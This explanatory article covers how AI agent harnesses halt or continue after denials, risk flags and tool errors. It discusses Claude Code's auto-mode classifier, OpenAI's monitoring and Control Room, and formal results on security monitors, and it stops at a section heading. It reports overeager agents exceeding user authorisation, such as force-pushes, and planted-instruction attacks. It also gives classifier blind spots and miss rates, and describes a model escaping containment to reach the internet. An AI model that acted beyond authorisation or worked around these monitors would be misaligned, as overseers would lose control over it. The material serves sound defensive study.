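# Fail-closed halting in AI agent pipelines: stopping on denials, risk flags and tool errors, and the audit trail it leaves

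## What does it mean for an agent run to halt fail-closed?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as querying a database, running a command or sending an email. Fail-closed halting means stopping the agent's work when an action is refused, looks dangerous or returns an error. In security engineering, a system is fail-closed if it blocks an action when it cannot establish permission for it, and fail-open if it lets the action happen anyway. For agents, "fail-closed" covers two separate designs, one that applies to a single action and one that applies to the whole task.

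### How an agent run works

A language model only writes text, and a program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how they work together. The harness sends the model the task, the conversation so far and the available tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. A gate checks the call and either allows or denies it. If the gate allows it, the harness executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call or the harness ends the work. An agent run is one such attempt at a task. Joshi treats the model's reply as a request, never a decision, so the harness has the power to stop a run.

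The gate may be a fixed rule, a classifier or a person who clicks a button. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a governance layer in which one service evaluates the organisation's policy and returns ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL, and a client library wrapped around each tool acts on the answer. The library therefore needs a rule for when no answer comes. A gate built on a language model also needs a rule for unusable answers, and programs now leave many decisions to models. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced 496 places where 40 open-source agentic systems call a model, and found that 48% of the outputs steer the program or run as code, and that 73% of those never reach a person.

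Suppose a shop has an agent that handles refunds. One run has six steps, built around a 450-dollar refund that Shaw uses as an illustration:

1. Read the customer's ticket.
2. Find the order.
3. Check that the order is eligible for a refund.
4. Issue a refund of 450 dollars.
5. Update the ledger.
6. Email the customer.

The first three steps only read. From step 4 on, every step changes something outside the agent.

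### Denials, risk flags and tool errors

A denial is a gate's decision that a call may not run. The gate decides before execution, so if the harness enforces the decision, an operator can be sure that the call changed nothing. But a denial does not show that anything was wrong with the call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail verified with the proof checker Lean and applies it to DTap, a collection of attack and benign episodes. The guardrail would have stopped a call in 72.6% of the attack episodes and 76.2% of the benign ones, most often for missing authority. On those figures, a denial is no evidence of an attack.

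A risk flag is a detector's signal that a call, a result or the run as a whole looks dangerous, and somebody still has to turn it into a decision. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) does this with a weighted sum over the tool, its arguments and the context:

R(call) = w_t · r(tool) + w_a · r(args) + w_c · r(context)

A person must approve the call when R reaches a threshold τ. A lower τ sends more harmless calls to that person, and a higher one lets more dangerous calls through. Flags can come before or after a tool runs, since OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, for example, lets a developer attach a check to a tool's input or to its output. A flag on the refund at step 4 may therefore mean that 450 dollars are about to leave the account or already have.

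A tool error occurs after the gate has allowed a call and the harness has attempted it, so it may be unclear whether the call took effect. Some errors are harmless. For example, a cancellation tool that accepts only pending orders returns an error for any other order and changes nothing. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) call this a loud and recoverable failure in *Reason Less, Verify More*. A time-out at step 4 is worse because the payment service may have paid the customer even though the reply was lost. Joshi found a similar case in the harness that supplied most of the evidence for Joshi's paper. A command with a three-second limit was reported as timed out but kept running and completed its side effect. Joshi therefore wants the harness to report "not run" for a call that never started and "outcome unknown" for one that may have started.

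Many failures trigger none of these signals. Reddy and colleagues ran a small model, gpt-4o-mini, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose tools execute any well-formed call, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failed runs, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. A harness that halts only on errors would not have stopped any of those runs.

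### The closed gate and the halted run

In the first sense, "fail-closed" means that a gate blocks a call when it cannot reach a decision. Park, Kim and Shim (2026) describe such a gate in *PolicyGuard*, although theirs screens the prompts that developers send to coding agents rather than tool calls. It blocks the prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns output that cannot be parsed, or loses its network connection. They justify this on the grounds that a missed detection exposes data permanently, while a false alarm causes a developer some inconvenience.

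In the second sense, "fail-closed" means that one denial, risk flag or tool error ends the whole run, whatever the state of the gate. A plain name for this design is "halt on first failure".

All four combinations of a gate that fails open or closed and a run that halts or continues exist. LEANGUARD's gate fails closed, refusing calls whose effect it cannot determine, such as general shell commands or market orders without a price, but a refusal does not end the run. In the medical cases, the guardrail denied the patient's registration, and most later calls failed because they had no patient to act on.

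One setting in OpenAI's guardrails library produces two more combinations. Each check in the library has a tripwire, and in OpenAI's agent toolkit a tripwire that fires throws an exception, which ends the run unless the surrounding program catches it. By default, if a check fails to execute, for example because its configuration names a model that does not exist, the library treats the tripwire as not having fired and the run continues. This combines an open gate with a halting run, because a broken check lets the run through but a tripwire that fires still halts it. In the strict setting, a broken check also raises an exception, so the gate is closed and the run halts.

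Reddy and colleagues chose the fourth combination, open on both counts. Their gates are short deterministic tests that check a proposed call against the database. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives a reason and may plan again. If the gate itself crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call through. They accepted that risk so that bugs in the gate wouldn't block good calls.

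A gate that strictly enforces its denials may still fail open, letting a call run when no decision arrives. Oathpost has one setting for what the policy decides and another, the fail mode, for what the client library does without a decision. By default, the fail mode lets the call run, raises an alert and writes a marker to a local journal. Shaw points out that if an operator switches a role to enforcement but doesn't change the fail mode, the gate still fails open.

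### Fail-safe defaults and fail-stop processors

The classic statement of the fail-closed principle is in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of its eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", asks designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have had access, which people notice quickly. An error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed in normal use. Another of the principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object.

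(OpenAI's library calls its default, the one in which a broken check lets the run continue, "Fail-Safe Mode". In the 1975 usage a fail-safe default is a refusal.)

The 1975 principle governs one access at a time. Saltzer and Schroeder note that if an owner revokes access to a file while somebody is using it, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but immediate withdrawal "may severely disrupt the user". They also count unauthorized denial of use as a security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of information. Halting on the first failure exposes a run to this violation, because anyone who can provoke a denial, perhaps by planting text in a customer's ticket, can stop the refunds.

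Their claim that people notice refusals quickly also assumes that someone is at the terminal. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports an experiment with four providers' agents in which one agent failed every time while the other three finished at the first attempt. The experimenters had started the failing agent's program without permission to write files. With nobody there to grant it, the program denied its own file-writing tools and then exited with a success status. The result looked like a finding about that provider's product until the experimenters probed the program directly and found the cause.

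The halted run descends from work on fault tolerance. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, built a method for designing reliable systems on an idealised machine that halts on any internal failure, and does so before the effects of the failure become visible. A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, split the definition into three properties:

- Halt on failure: the processor stops instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
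- Failure status: any other processor can detect that it has stopped.
- Stable storage: part of its memory survives the failure, and every other processor can read it.

Halting alone does not finish the task, so the second and third properties let another processor detect the halt and resume the task from the surviving memory.

Schneider acknowledged that real processors satisfy none of the three properties and that finite hardware can only approximate them. The approximation runs the same program on k + 1 processors and keeps copies of the stable storage on 2k + 1. Whenever the program writes to storage, the storage processes compare the k + 1 requests. If any request is missing or differs from the others, they reject the write and trigger a halt. The group behaves like a fail-stop processor as long as no more than k components fail.

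A harness can halt on failure and still lack this guarantee. Schneider's machine delays each write until the copies agree on it, so it never releases a faulty result. An agent run has no second copy to compare with, and each step takes effect as it runs. If the refund run fails at step 5, the customer already has the money.

Both traditions rest on the assumption that inaction is safe, or at least safer than error, but this can be false for a machine in motion. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots controlled by a language model. The gate rejects ordinary mission steps if a signature is invalid, data is stale or the policy checker crashes. A separate policy covers a few emergency actions, including stopping, releasing dangerous force and calling for human help, so that a fault in the gate does not leave the robot frozen in a harmful position.

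### Six responses to a failed step

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, divides enforcement into choosing an action when an agent's plan breaks a safety rule and determining whether that action restores safety for the task as a whole. The second part is harder to satisfy, and the six available responses differ in how well they do so.

The mildest response is to log the event and carry on. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes an "observe" mode in which the gate evaluates each call and records its decision, but the call always proceeds. Operators use it to try out a new policy without disrupting anyone's work. Another response is to retry the same call. This suits a passing fault, such as a dropped connection, but does little against a denial, because a fixed rule will block the same call until circumstances change.

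Under deny-and-continue, the call does not run, but the agent receives a message and may try another way. In OpenAI's toolkit, this option is called "reject content", and another option raises an exception and halts. Joshi thinks a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, so the message should say who or what refused and that the action did not happen. Joshi leaves open whether models then stop trying. Many designs therefore need an escalation limit, a number of denials after which the harness ends the run or calls a person. Too low a limit cuts off legitimate alternatives, and Joshi doesn't suggest a number.

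A pause leaves the decision to a person. The run keeps its state and waits until someone approves or rejects the call, so pausing works only if someone is available to respond. A scheduled job that asks for approval at 3 a.m. may wait until the office opens, or forever. Joshi therefore recommends that an unattended run immediately refuse anything that needs a person's approval.

Ending the run means that no further tool starts and no further request goes to the model. Even this takes some engineering. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode of the harness, the result immediately came back as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to its end in all three trials. The most drastic response ends the run and also undoes its effects, by restoring a saved state or by issuing opposite actions, such as a new charge to cancel a refund. It requires a reverse action for every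 step that changed something, and some steps, such as sending an email, have none.

Suppose steps 1 to 4 of the refund run are complete, and the gate denies step 5 because the agent's role is not allowed to write to the ledger.

| Response | Step 5, the ledger | Step 6, the email | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and carry on | The update runs, against the rule | Goes out | Money paid, ledger correct, a violation in the log |
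| Retry | The gate denies it again unless the permission has changed | Waits | Money paid, ledger wrong, another response still needed |
| Deny-and-continue | Does not run; the agent receives the reason | Up to the agent | Money paid; the agent may report the gap, skip it or look for another way to write the entry |
| Pause for a person | Waits | Waits | Money paid, ledger wrong until somebody answers |
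| End the run | Does not run | Does not go out | Money paid, ledger wrong, customer uninformed |
| End the run and undo | Does not run | Does not go out | Refund reversed if the payment service permits it; ledger correct, an eligible customer unpaid |

A stricter response doesn't reliably leave things in a better state. If the run ends, as the rule requires, the shop's books are missing 450 dollars. The books would be right if the agent logged the refusal and carried on, but that breaks the rule. Which response is better depends on why the gate refused. If the role lacked a permission it should have had, the update was harmless and ending the run is a false halt. If the refusal was the first sign that a forged ticket had steered the agent, halting keeps the agent from doing more, although the refund has already gone out.

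A stopped run can leave partial effects from the steps it completed, such as the payment here. These effects depend on where in the sequence the failure occurs. If the gate had denied step 4, stopping the run would have left no partial effects, because the agent had only read data by then.

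## What do systems in use today do when a step is denied or flagged?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks a call that looks dangerous and lets the agent continue. It brings in a person only after repeated denials. Some research systems let an operator choose a different response for each rule. OpenAI, which has to contain models that are still in training, stops the whole job.

### How auto mode decides on a call

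Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a second model, the classifier, reviews calls in the user's place. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Each call goes through these steps, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

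1. Permission rules come first. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule puts it to the user, and an allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command, because the most dangerous calls would otherwise skip the classifier.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder run without further review, apart from a few protected files. The user can inspect such edits later in version control.
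3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, John Hughes describes a two-stage classifier for tool calls. The first stage answers block or allow in a single token and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the second stage reasons step by step about the same input before deciding, which clears most of the false alarms. Reasoning only about calls that the first stage blocks saves computing time.

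Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations because they could sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results because attackers can plant instructions in them. The classifier therefore lacks some useful evidence. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

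Anthropic writes the classifier's rules in ordinary prose. A hard rule, such as the one against sending private data outside, applies regardless of what the user wants. A user can override a soft rule only by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project, but "clean up the repo" does not.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the denial as the result of that call. In most sessions the only reason given is the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Hughes adds that the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. The agent then continues with the task.

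Suspicious content gets a milder response than a suspicious tool call. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions, and if it finds any, the harness adds a warning and still passes the result to the agent. Delegation is handled similarly. The classifier can block an agent from delegating a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own task, but if it flags the finished work, the agent still receives the report with a warning at the top.

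### Three denials in a row or twenty in a session

Anthropic chose not to halt at the first denial because some denials are false alarms. Hughes argues that if every false alarm ended the session, the system would be hard to use for long tasks, whereas under deny-and-continue the agent retries once and usually finds another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial by the classifier. Halting at the first denial would have cut all of those sessions short, whether or not the denial was correct.

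Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Users cannot change these limits. The session count resets only when it reaches twenty, so approved calls and pauses after three blocks in a row don't lower it. An agent that has one in every ten calls blocked will therefore reach the limit after about 200 calls, even if it behaves sensibly after each block.

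Anthropic has changed what Claude Code does when nobody is at the terminal. In Hughes's account, a run started from a script ended when it reached either limit, because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the call doesn't run but the agent keeps working, unless the operator has connected a program that answers permission requests.

This weakens a safeguard, since Hughes presented the limit as protection against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pushing for an outcome the user wouldn't want. In an unattended run, such an agent can now keep trying, and each new variant of the call is another that the classifier might miss. An operator who wants the old behaviour has to count the denials and end the run from outside.

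Claude Code has stricter modes for unattended runs. A scripted run now starts in manual mode unless the operator chooses otherwise. In that mode, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval and hasn't received it from a rule or a program, which matches Joshi's advice for unattended runs. For locked-down scripts, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends "dontAsk" mode, which permits only what the operator approved in advance and never waits for an answer. In both modes, the run still continues after a denial.

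### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three samples. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, used to measure how often the classifier blocks harmless work. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside.

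| Sample | What the rate measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in the first sample, but it also lets through dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because even a small rate of false alarms adds up over long tasks.

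The 17% comes from about nine misses, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push.

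An independent stress test from April 2026 found that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. This is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the two tests sampled different things. Anthropic collected actions from its employees' daily work, while the stress test concentrated on tasks in which it was unclear how far the user's permission went. Anthropic's own classifier made most of its mistakes in such cases. Auto mode also misses harmful edits inside the project folder, however good the classifier is, because those edits never reach it.

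The chance that a given session goes wrong also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, so neither figure measures it alone. The 17% is the better guide to ordinary coding with fairly clear instructions, while the 81% is more relevant to an agent that works from loose requests on shared infrastructure.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. It did so after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and sent Anthropic some of the successful ones. The miss rate over all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never received. Among these, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had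 caught.

In a second outside evaluation, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks through planted instructions ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to prevent, so the result is limited evidence of how well the gate works.

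### The comparison with human approvers

In August 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for most of its plans, arguing that a gate that misses one dangerous action in six may still be better than the person it replaces. Users were approving 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A high approval rate is expected because most prompts concern routine commands, but Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users click through without reading.

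Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers and auto mode both allowed the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

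This is good evidence that a long series of prompts makes a poor gate, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code or data at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study left out the ambiguous cases that the classifier handles worst. A gate must also let harmless commands through, and the published comparison has no figure for how many of those the testers refused.

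Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026, a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in users and tasks may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

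### Choosing a response for each rule

Auto mode responds to every classifier block with a denial and a reason. Rule languages for agents let the operator choose the response. In AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, the conditions to test, and the response if the conditions hold. The response can be to stop the run, ask a person, carry out a substitute action, or make the model reconsider its plan.

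Progent, a system from the same year by Shi, He and colleagues, uses permission policies that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. Each policy can name a fallback for a blocked call, which ends the run, asks the user or returns a message to the agent. The default is to return a message, so Progent denies and continues unless the operator chooses another fallback, and operators can set it to halt on the first failure for particular tools.

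For the refund agent, an operator with such a language might write these rules:

- If a refund exceeds 400 dollars, ask a person.
- If the agent tries to pay an account that doesn't belong to the customer, end the run.
- If the agent tries to email an address that isn't on the order, block the email and return a message.
- If the ledger refuses an entry, file a correction request with the accounts team instead.

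The 450-dollar refund would then wait for approval before any money moved. For the failed ledger entry in the earlier example, the substitute action would alert the accounts team, so the error in the books would not go unnoticed. An operator can match the response to the potential harm and reserve a full halt for violations that suggest an attack.

The drawback of rules is that somebody has to foresee each violation and express it as a condition a program can test. It is easy to write a rule for a 400-dollar limit but hard to write one for whether the user really authorised an action, which is the question Anthropic gave to a classifier. Rules and classifiers therefore complement each other, and Claude Code uses both.

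One of Claude Code's fixed rules combines three of the responses. If the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown and keeps the prompt open. If nobody presses a key, Claude Code denies the command, tells the agent what to do instead and lets it continue. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such deletions without asking until the user sends a new message.

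### Stopping a whole job at OpenAI

IT Brief UK reported that when OpenAI's monitor pauses a long-running session, the user can review the case and choose whether the model should continue. A training run, by contrast, consists of many agent runs that no user is watching, and the people responsible for it hear of a problem only through an alert.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how those alerts work. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the sequence of events as a whole. Like Anthropic's two stages, this applies a light check to everything and a more intensive one only to what looks suspicious. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20%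 of the computing power that the monitored models use.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces the activity. If a violation of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". The rule is fail-closed in that doubt leads to a pause, but the job keeps running until a person acts. Even if everyone keeps to the schedule, it can run for an hour after monitoring surfaces the activity.

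An incident on 20 September showed why that last step matters. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. That is five times as long as the August rule gives a team to clear an alert. Detection was well within its target time, and the failure occurred between the alert and the stop, when a person may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had already happened.

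OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system it had by November for stopping jobs. The system, also called Control Room, tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

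The design addresses two weaknesses of an ordinary stop button. The software that runs the model enforces the stop, so it doesn't depend on each research team building a working shutdown into its own job. The gate also fails closed. If Control Room breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the covered jobs until the service returns. A fault in Control Room could therefore halt all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs at once, a kind of risk that few operators of customer-facing agents would accept.

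OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, places this system within a wider set of safeguards. According to the summary in 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), the monitoring system now automatically pauses a job and notifies the security team when it detects that a model has broken through its restrictions and reached the live internet. The pause for that kind of breach no longer has to wait for a team to finish its half-hour review.

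The 35 seconds run from the decision to stop, not from the moment the model does something wrong. Under the August targets, detection alone could take half an hour. An agent can make many tool calls in that time, and stopping it faster after detection would not prevent them. Control Room also acts on the model, not its tools, so a program the agent has already started may keep running, like the command that Joshi interrupted.

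## What does stopping guarantee, what state does it leave, and can the run be resumed?

Stopping a run prevents the agent from taking further steps, but it doesn't undo completed steps or finish the task. Computer scientists worked out exactly what stopping guarantees for ordinary programs long before AI agents existed, and their results also apply to agent runs.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

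In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and end it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system security mechanisms work this way, and so does a harness that halts a run on the first denial. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens, so it cannot enforce a requirement that something good eventually happens.

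The proof rests on how little information the monitor has. It has a record of the steps so far but no knowledge of the steps to come, and the program may end at any moment. Every sequence of steps that the monitor lets through must therefore be acceptable as it stands, even if nothing follows. The monitor must also be able to detect any violation after a finite number of steps. Write σ for a run, σ[..i] for its first i steps and τ for a possible continuation. A policy P is a safety property if:

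whenever σ breaks P, there is some i such that σ[..i] followed by τ breaks P, for every τ

In other words, every violation has a point of no return, and the monitor has to stop the run before that point.

The rule "never refund more than 400 dollars without approval" is a safety property, because once the agent has paid 450 dollars without approval, nothing it does later can make the run comply. A monitor can enforce this rule by stopping the run just before the payment. The rule "every refund has a ledger entry" is not a safety property, because the run breaks it right after the payment but can fix this in the next step by adding the entry. If the monitor allows the payment, the run may end before the entry is made. If it halts the run instead, it blocks a run that might have recorded the refund properly.

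Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. Schneider shows this with a rule that limits how long a user may wait for a resource, and the same reasoning applies to the ledger. If the rule requires an entry within ten steps of the payment, a monitor can enforce it by ending the run before the eleventh step, but the ledger still lacks the entry. If the rule requires an entry within ten seconds, stopping the run doesn't help because time keeps passing.

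Stopping a run earlier than necessary can never break a safety property, so a very strict gate looks good to anyone who counts only violations. A gate that refuses every call enforces all the safety properties an operator could reasonably want, but the agent gets nothing done.

Schneider also considered monitors that, like deny-and-continue, notify the program of a refused step and let it try another. Letting monitors choose between notifying the program and terminating it would not enlarge the set of policies they can enforce. When the gate checks a rule correctly, halting therefore adds little to the denial, since the forbidden call doesn't run either way. Halting does protect against later calls that the gate would wrongly allow.

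### Monitors that can skip, add or repair steps

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) examined monitors that can also change what a program does. They modelled four kinds of monitor as automata, abstract machines that take in the actions a program attempts and output the actions that happen. Each kind has a rough counterpart in agent harnesses.

| Monitor | Powers | Counterpart in an agent run | If the gate refuses the ledger entry |
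|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Accept an action or end the program | Halt on first failure | The run ends with the refund paid |
| Suppression automaton | Also drop single actions | Deny-and-continue | The entry doesn't happen, and the agent can still email the customer |
| Insertion automaton | Accept actions, add new ones or end the program | Clean-up before a halt | The harness alerts the accounts team and ends the run |
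| Edit automaton | Drop actions and add new ones | Repair | The harness files a correction request in place of the entry, and the run continues |

The match is loosest for deny-and-continue, because the formal model has no equivalent of the message that tells an agent about a denial.

Ligatti and colleagues illustrate the differences with a program that acquires a resource, uses it up to twice and then releases it, under an operator who permits only one use. When the program attempts a second use, a truncation automaton ends the program before it releases the resource. A suppression automaton drops the second use and lets the program go on to release the resource. An insertion automaton releases the resource itself and then halts. In an agent run, the unreleased resource might be a locked customer record or a half-finished booking, so a harness that halts runs needs its own cleanup code.

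If an edit automaton may delay actions, its extra powers let it enforce any property of runs that eventually end. It holds actions back until the whole sequence satisfies the policy, then releases them together. In one example from the 2003 paper, a customer who takes n apples must pay for n apples, and the monitor lets the two actions through only as a pair. A harness built this way would hold the 450-dollar refund until the ledger entry had passed the gate. If step 5 were denied, the customer would not receive the refund, but the books would still be correct.

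*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the earlier analysis to programs that may run forever. It shows that holding actions back still works if a valid run keeps returning to a point where it satisfies the policy. An agent that always issued a new refund before recording the previous one would never reach such a point, so the monitor would hold back its payments indefinitely.

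In most agent runs, the harness can rarely delay an action. Ligatti and colleagues also analysed monitors that must let each valid action through before considering the next. They regard this as the right standard for interactive programs, which need a result from each action before they can continue. Under this standard, if the program may attempt its actions in any order, all four kinds of monitor can enforce safety properties and nothing more. An agent run is interactive in this sense, since the model receives the result of one call before it produces the next. To hold back the refund, the harness would have to give the model an invented confirmation from the payment service. It would be more honest to change the tool so that it returns "refund queued" and pays only after the ledger entry is in place.

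Some actions must take effect before a monitor can see their results, whatever the design. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because nobody can reply until the email has reached them.

### The guarantee covers only what the gate checks

All these results assume that the monitor receives every relevant action and can stop it. One of Schneider's policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, before the read and after it, and rejects any message in the second. But the policy holds only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way of sending, some of which may be deep in the system. An agent that can run shell commands has many ways to send data without an email tool, such as a web request or an upload to a shared code repository.

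A gate that checks one call at a time can also miss a violation made up of several permitted calls. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a failed software deployment. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the code, record a review, and direct live traffic to the selected version, but live traffic must not reach unreviewed code. If the agent skips the review, the gate receives the same traffic request as in a proper run, so without a record of earlier calls it has to return the same decision.

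Zhu and Wang's system keeps that memory and also checks each new subgoal before the agent may pursue it. Someone first approves the task as a structured contract that fixes the forbidden states, the available resources and the permitted sequences of actions. A subgoal may narrow the contract but not widen it. The system was tested on 48 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same task, starting state and tools, but the agent's plan stayed within the task in one and drifted outside it in the other.

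The system completed all 48 benign cases, and none of the 48 drifted cases reached a forbidden state. A plain list of permitted actions let 33 of the drifted cases reach one. A check of the final state also let 33 through and detected the problem only afterwards.

In 38 of the drifted cases, the system refused a change of plan before any protected effect (an outside change the gate controls) occurred. It suspended another five because the policy or the relevant facts had changed since the approval. In the other five, the agent attempted its steps in a forbidden order, and the permitted opening steps ran before the gate denied the next one. So a gate can stop every bad run in time and still leave partial effects from the steps it permitted.

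The zero comes from cases that Zhu and Wang constructed themselves, so it is not an estimate of how agents in general would fare. Their system works only in small domains where somebody has listed every action and its consequences. Within those domains, they also prove that no forbidden state can occur, provided that every protected effect passes through the gate, the action executed is the one the gate checked, and the policy cannot change between the check and the effect. An operator has to establish these conditions separately for each real system.

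### Checking before the first irreversible step

When the refund run ends at step 5, the books are wrong even though the gate has enforced every rule. The simplest remedy is to discover the problem earlier. If the agent's role lacked permission to write to the ledger, that was already true when the run began, so the harness could have checked steps 4, 5 and 6 against the gate's rules before executing step 4, and stopped while the agent had only read data.

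Checking in advance works well for permissions and fixed rules, but it cannot show whether the ledger service will go down after the payment or whether somebody will change the policy in the meantime. Many agents also choose their steps as they go, so there may be no complete plan to check. Zhu and Wang require the agent to declare every sequence of actions that a subgoal might lead to, which is practical only if the possible actions are few and well understood.

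Reordering the steps also helps. According to arc42's *saga pattern*, part of a guide for software architects, a common error is placing an irreversible action such as a payout or an email too early. The refund agent could write a pending ledger entry first, then pay, and email the customer last. If the gate refused the entry, no money would have moved. If the payment failed, the shop could cancel the entry in its own database, and the customer would not have received a false confirmation.

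A database transaction gives a stronger guarantee, because its changes take effect together or not at all. If the refund were store credit in the shop's own database, steps 4 and 5 could form one transaction, and a denial at step 5 would cancel both. But the shop's transactions don't normally include payments made through an outside service or emails sent to the customer.

Long transactions also delay other work. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) explains that a database usually locks the records a transaction uses until the transaction ends. It cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks, where transactions block each other, grows with the fourth power of transaction size. If an agent's whole run were one transaction and paused overnight for approval, the order and the ledger might stay locked until morning.

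### Undoing the completed steps

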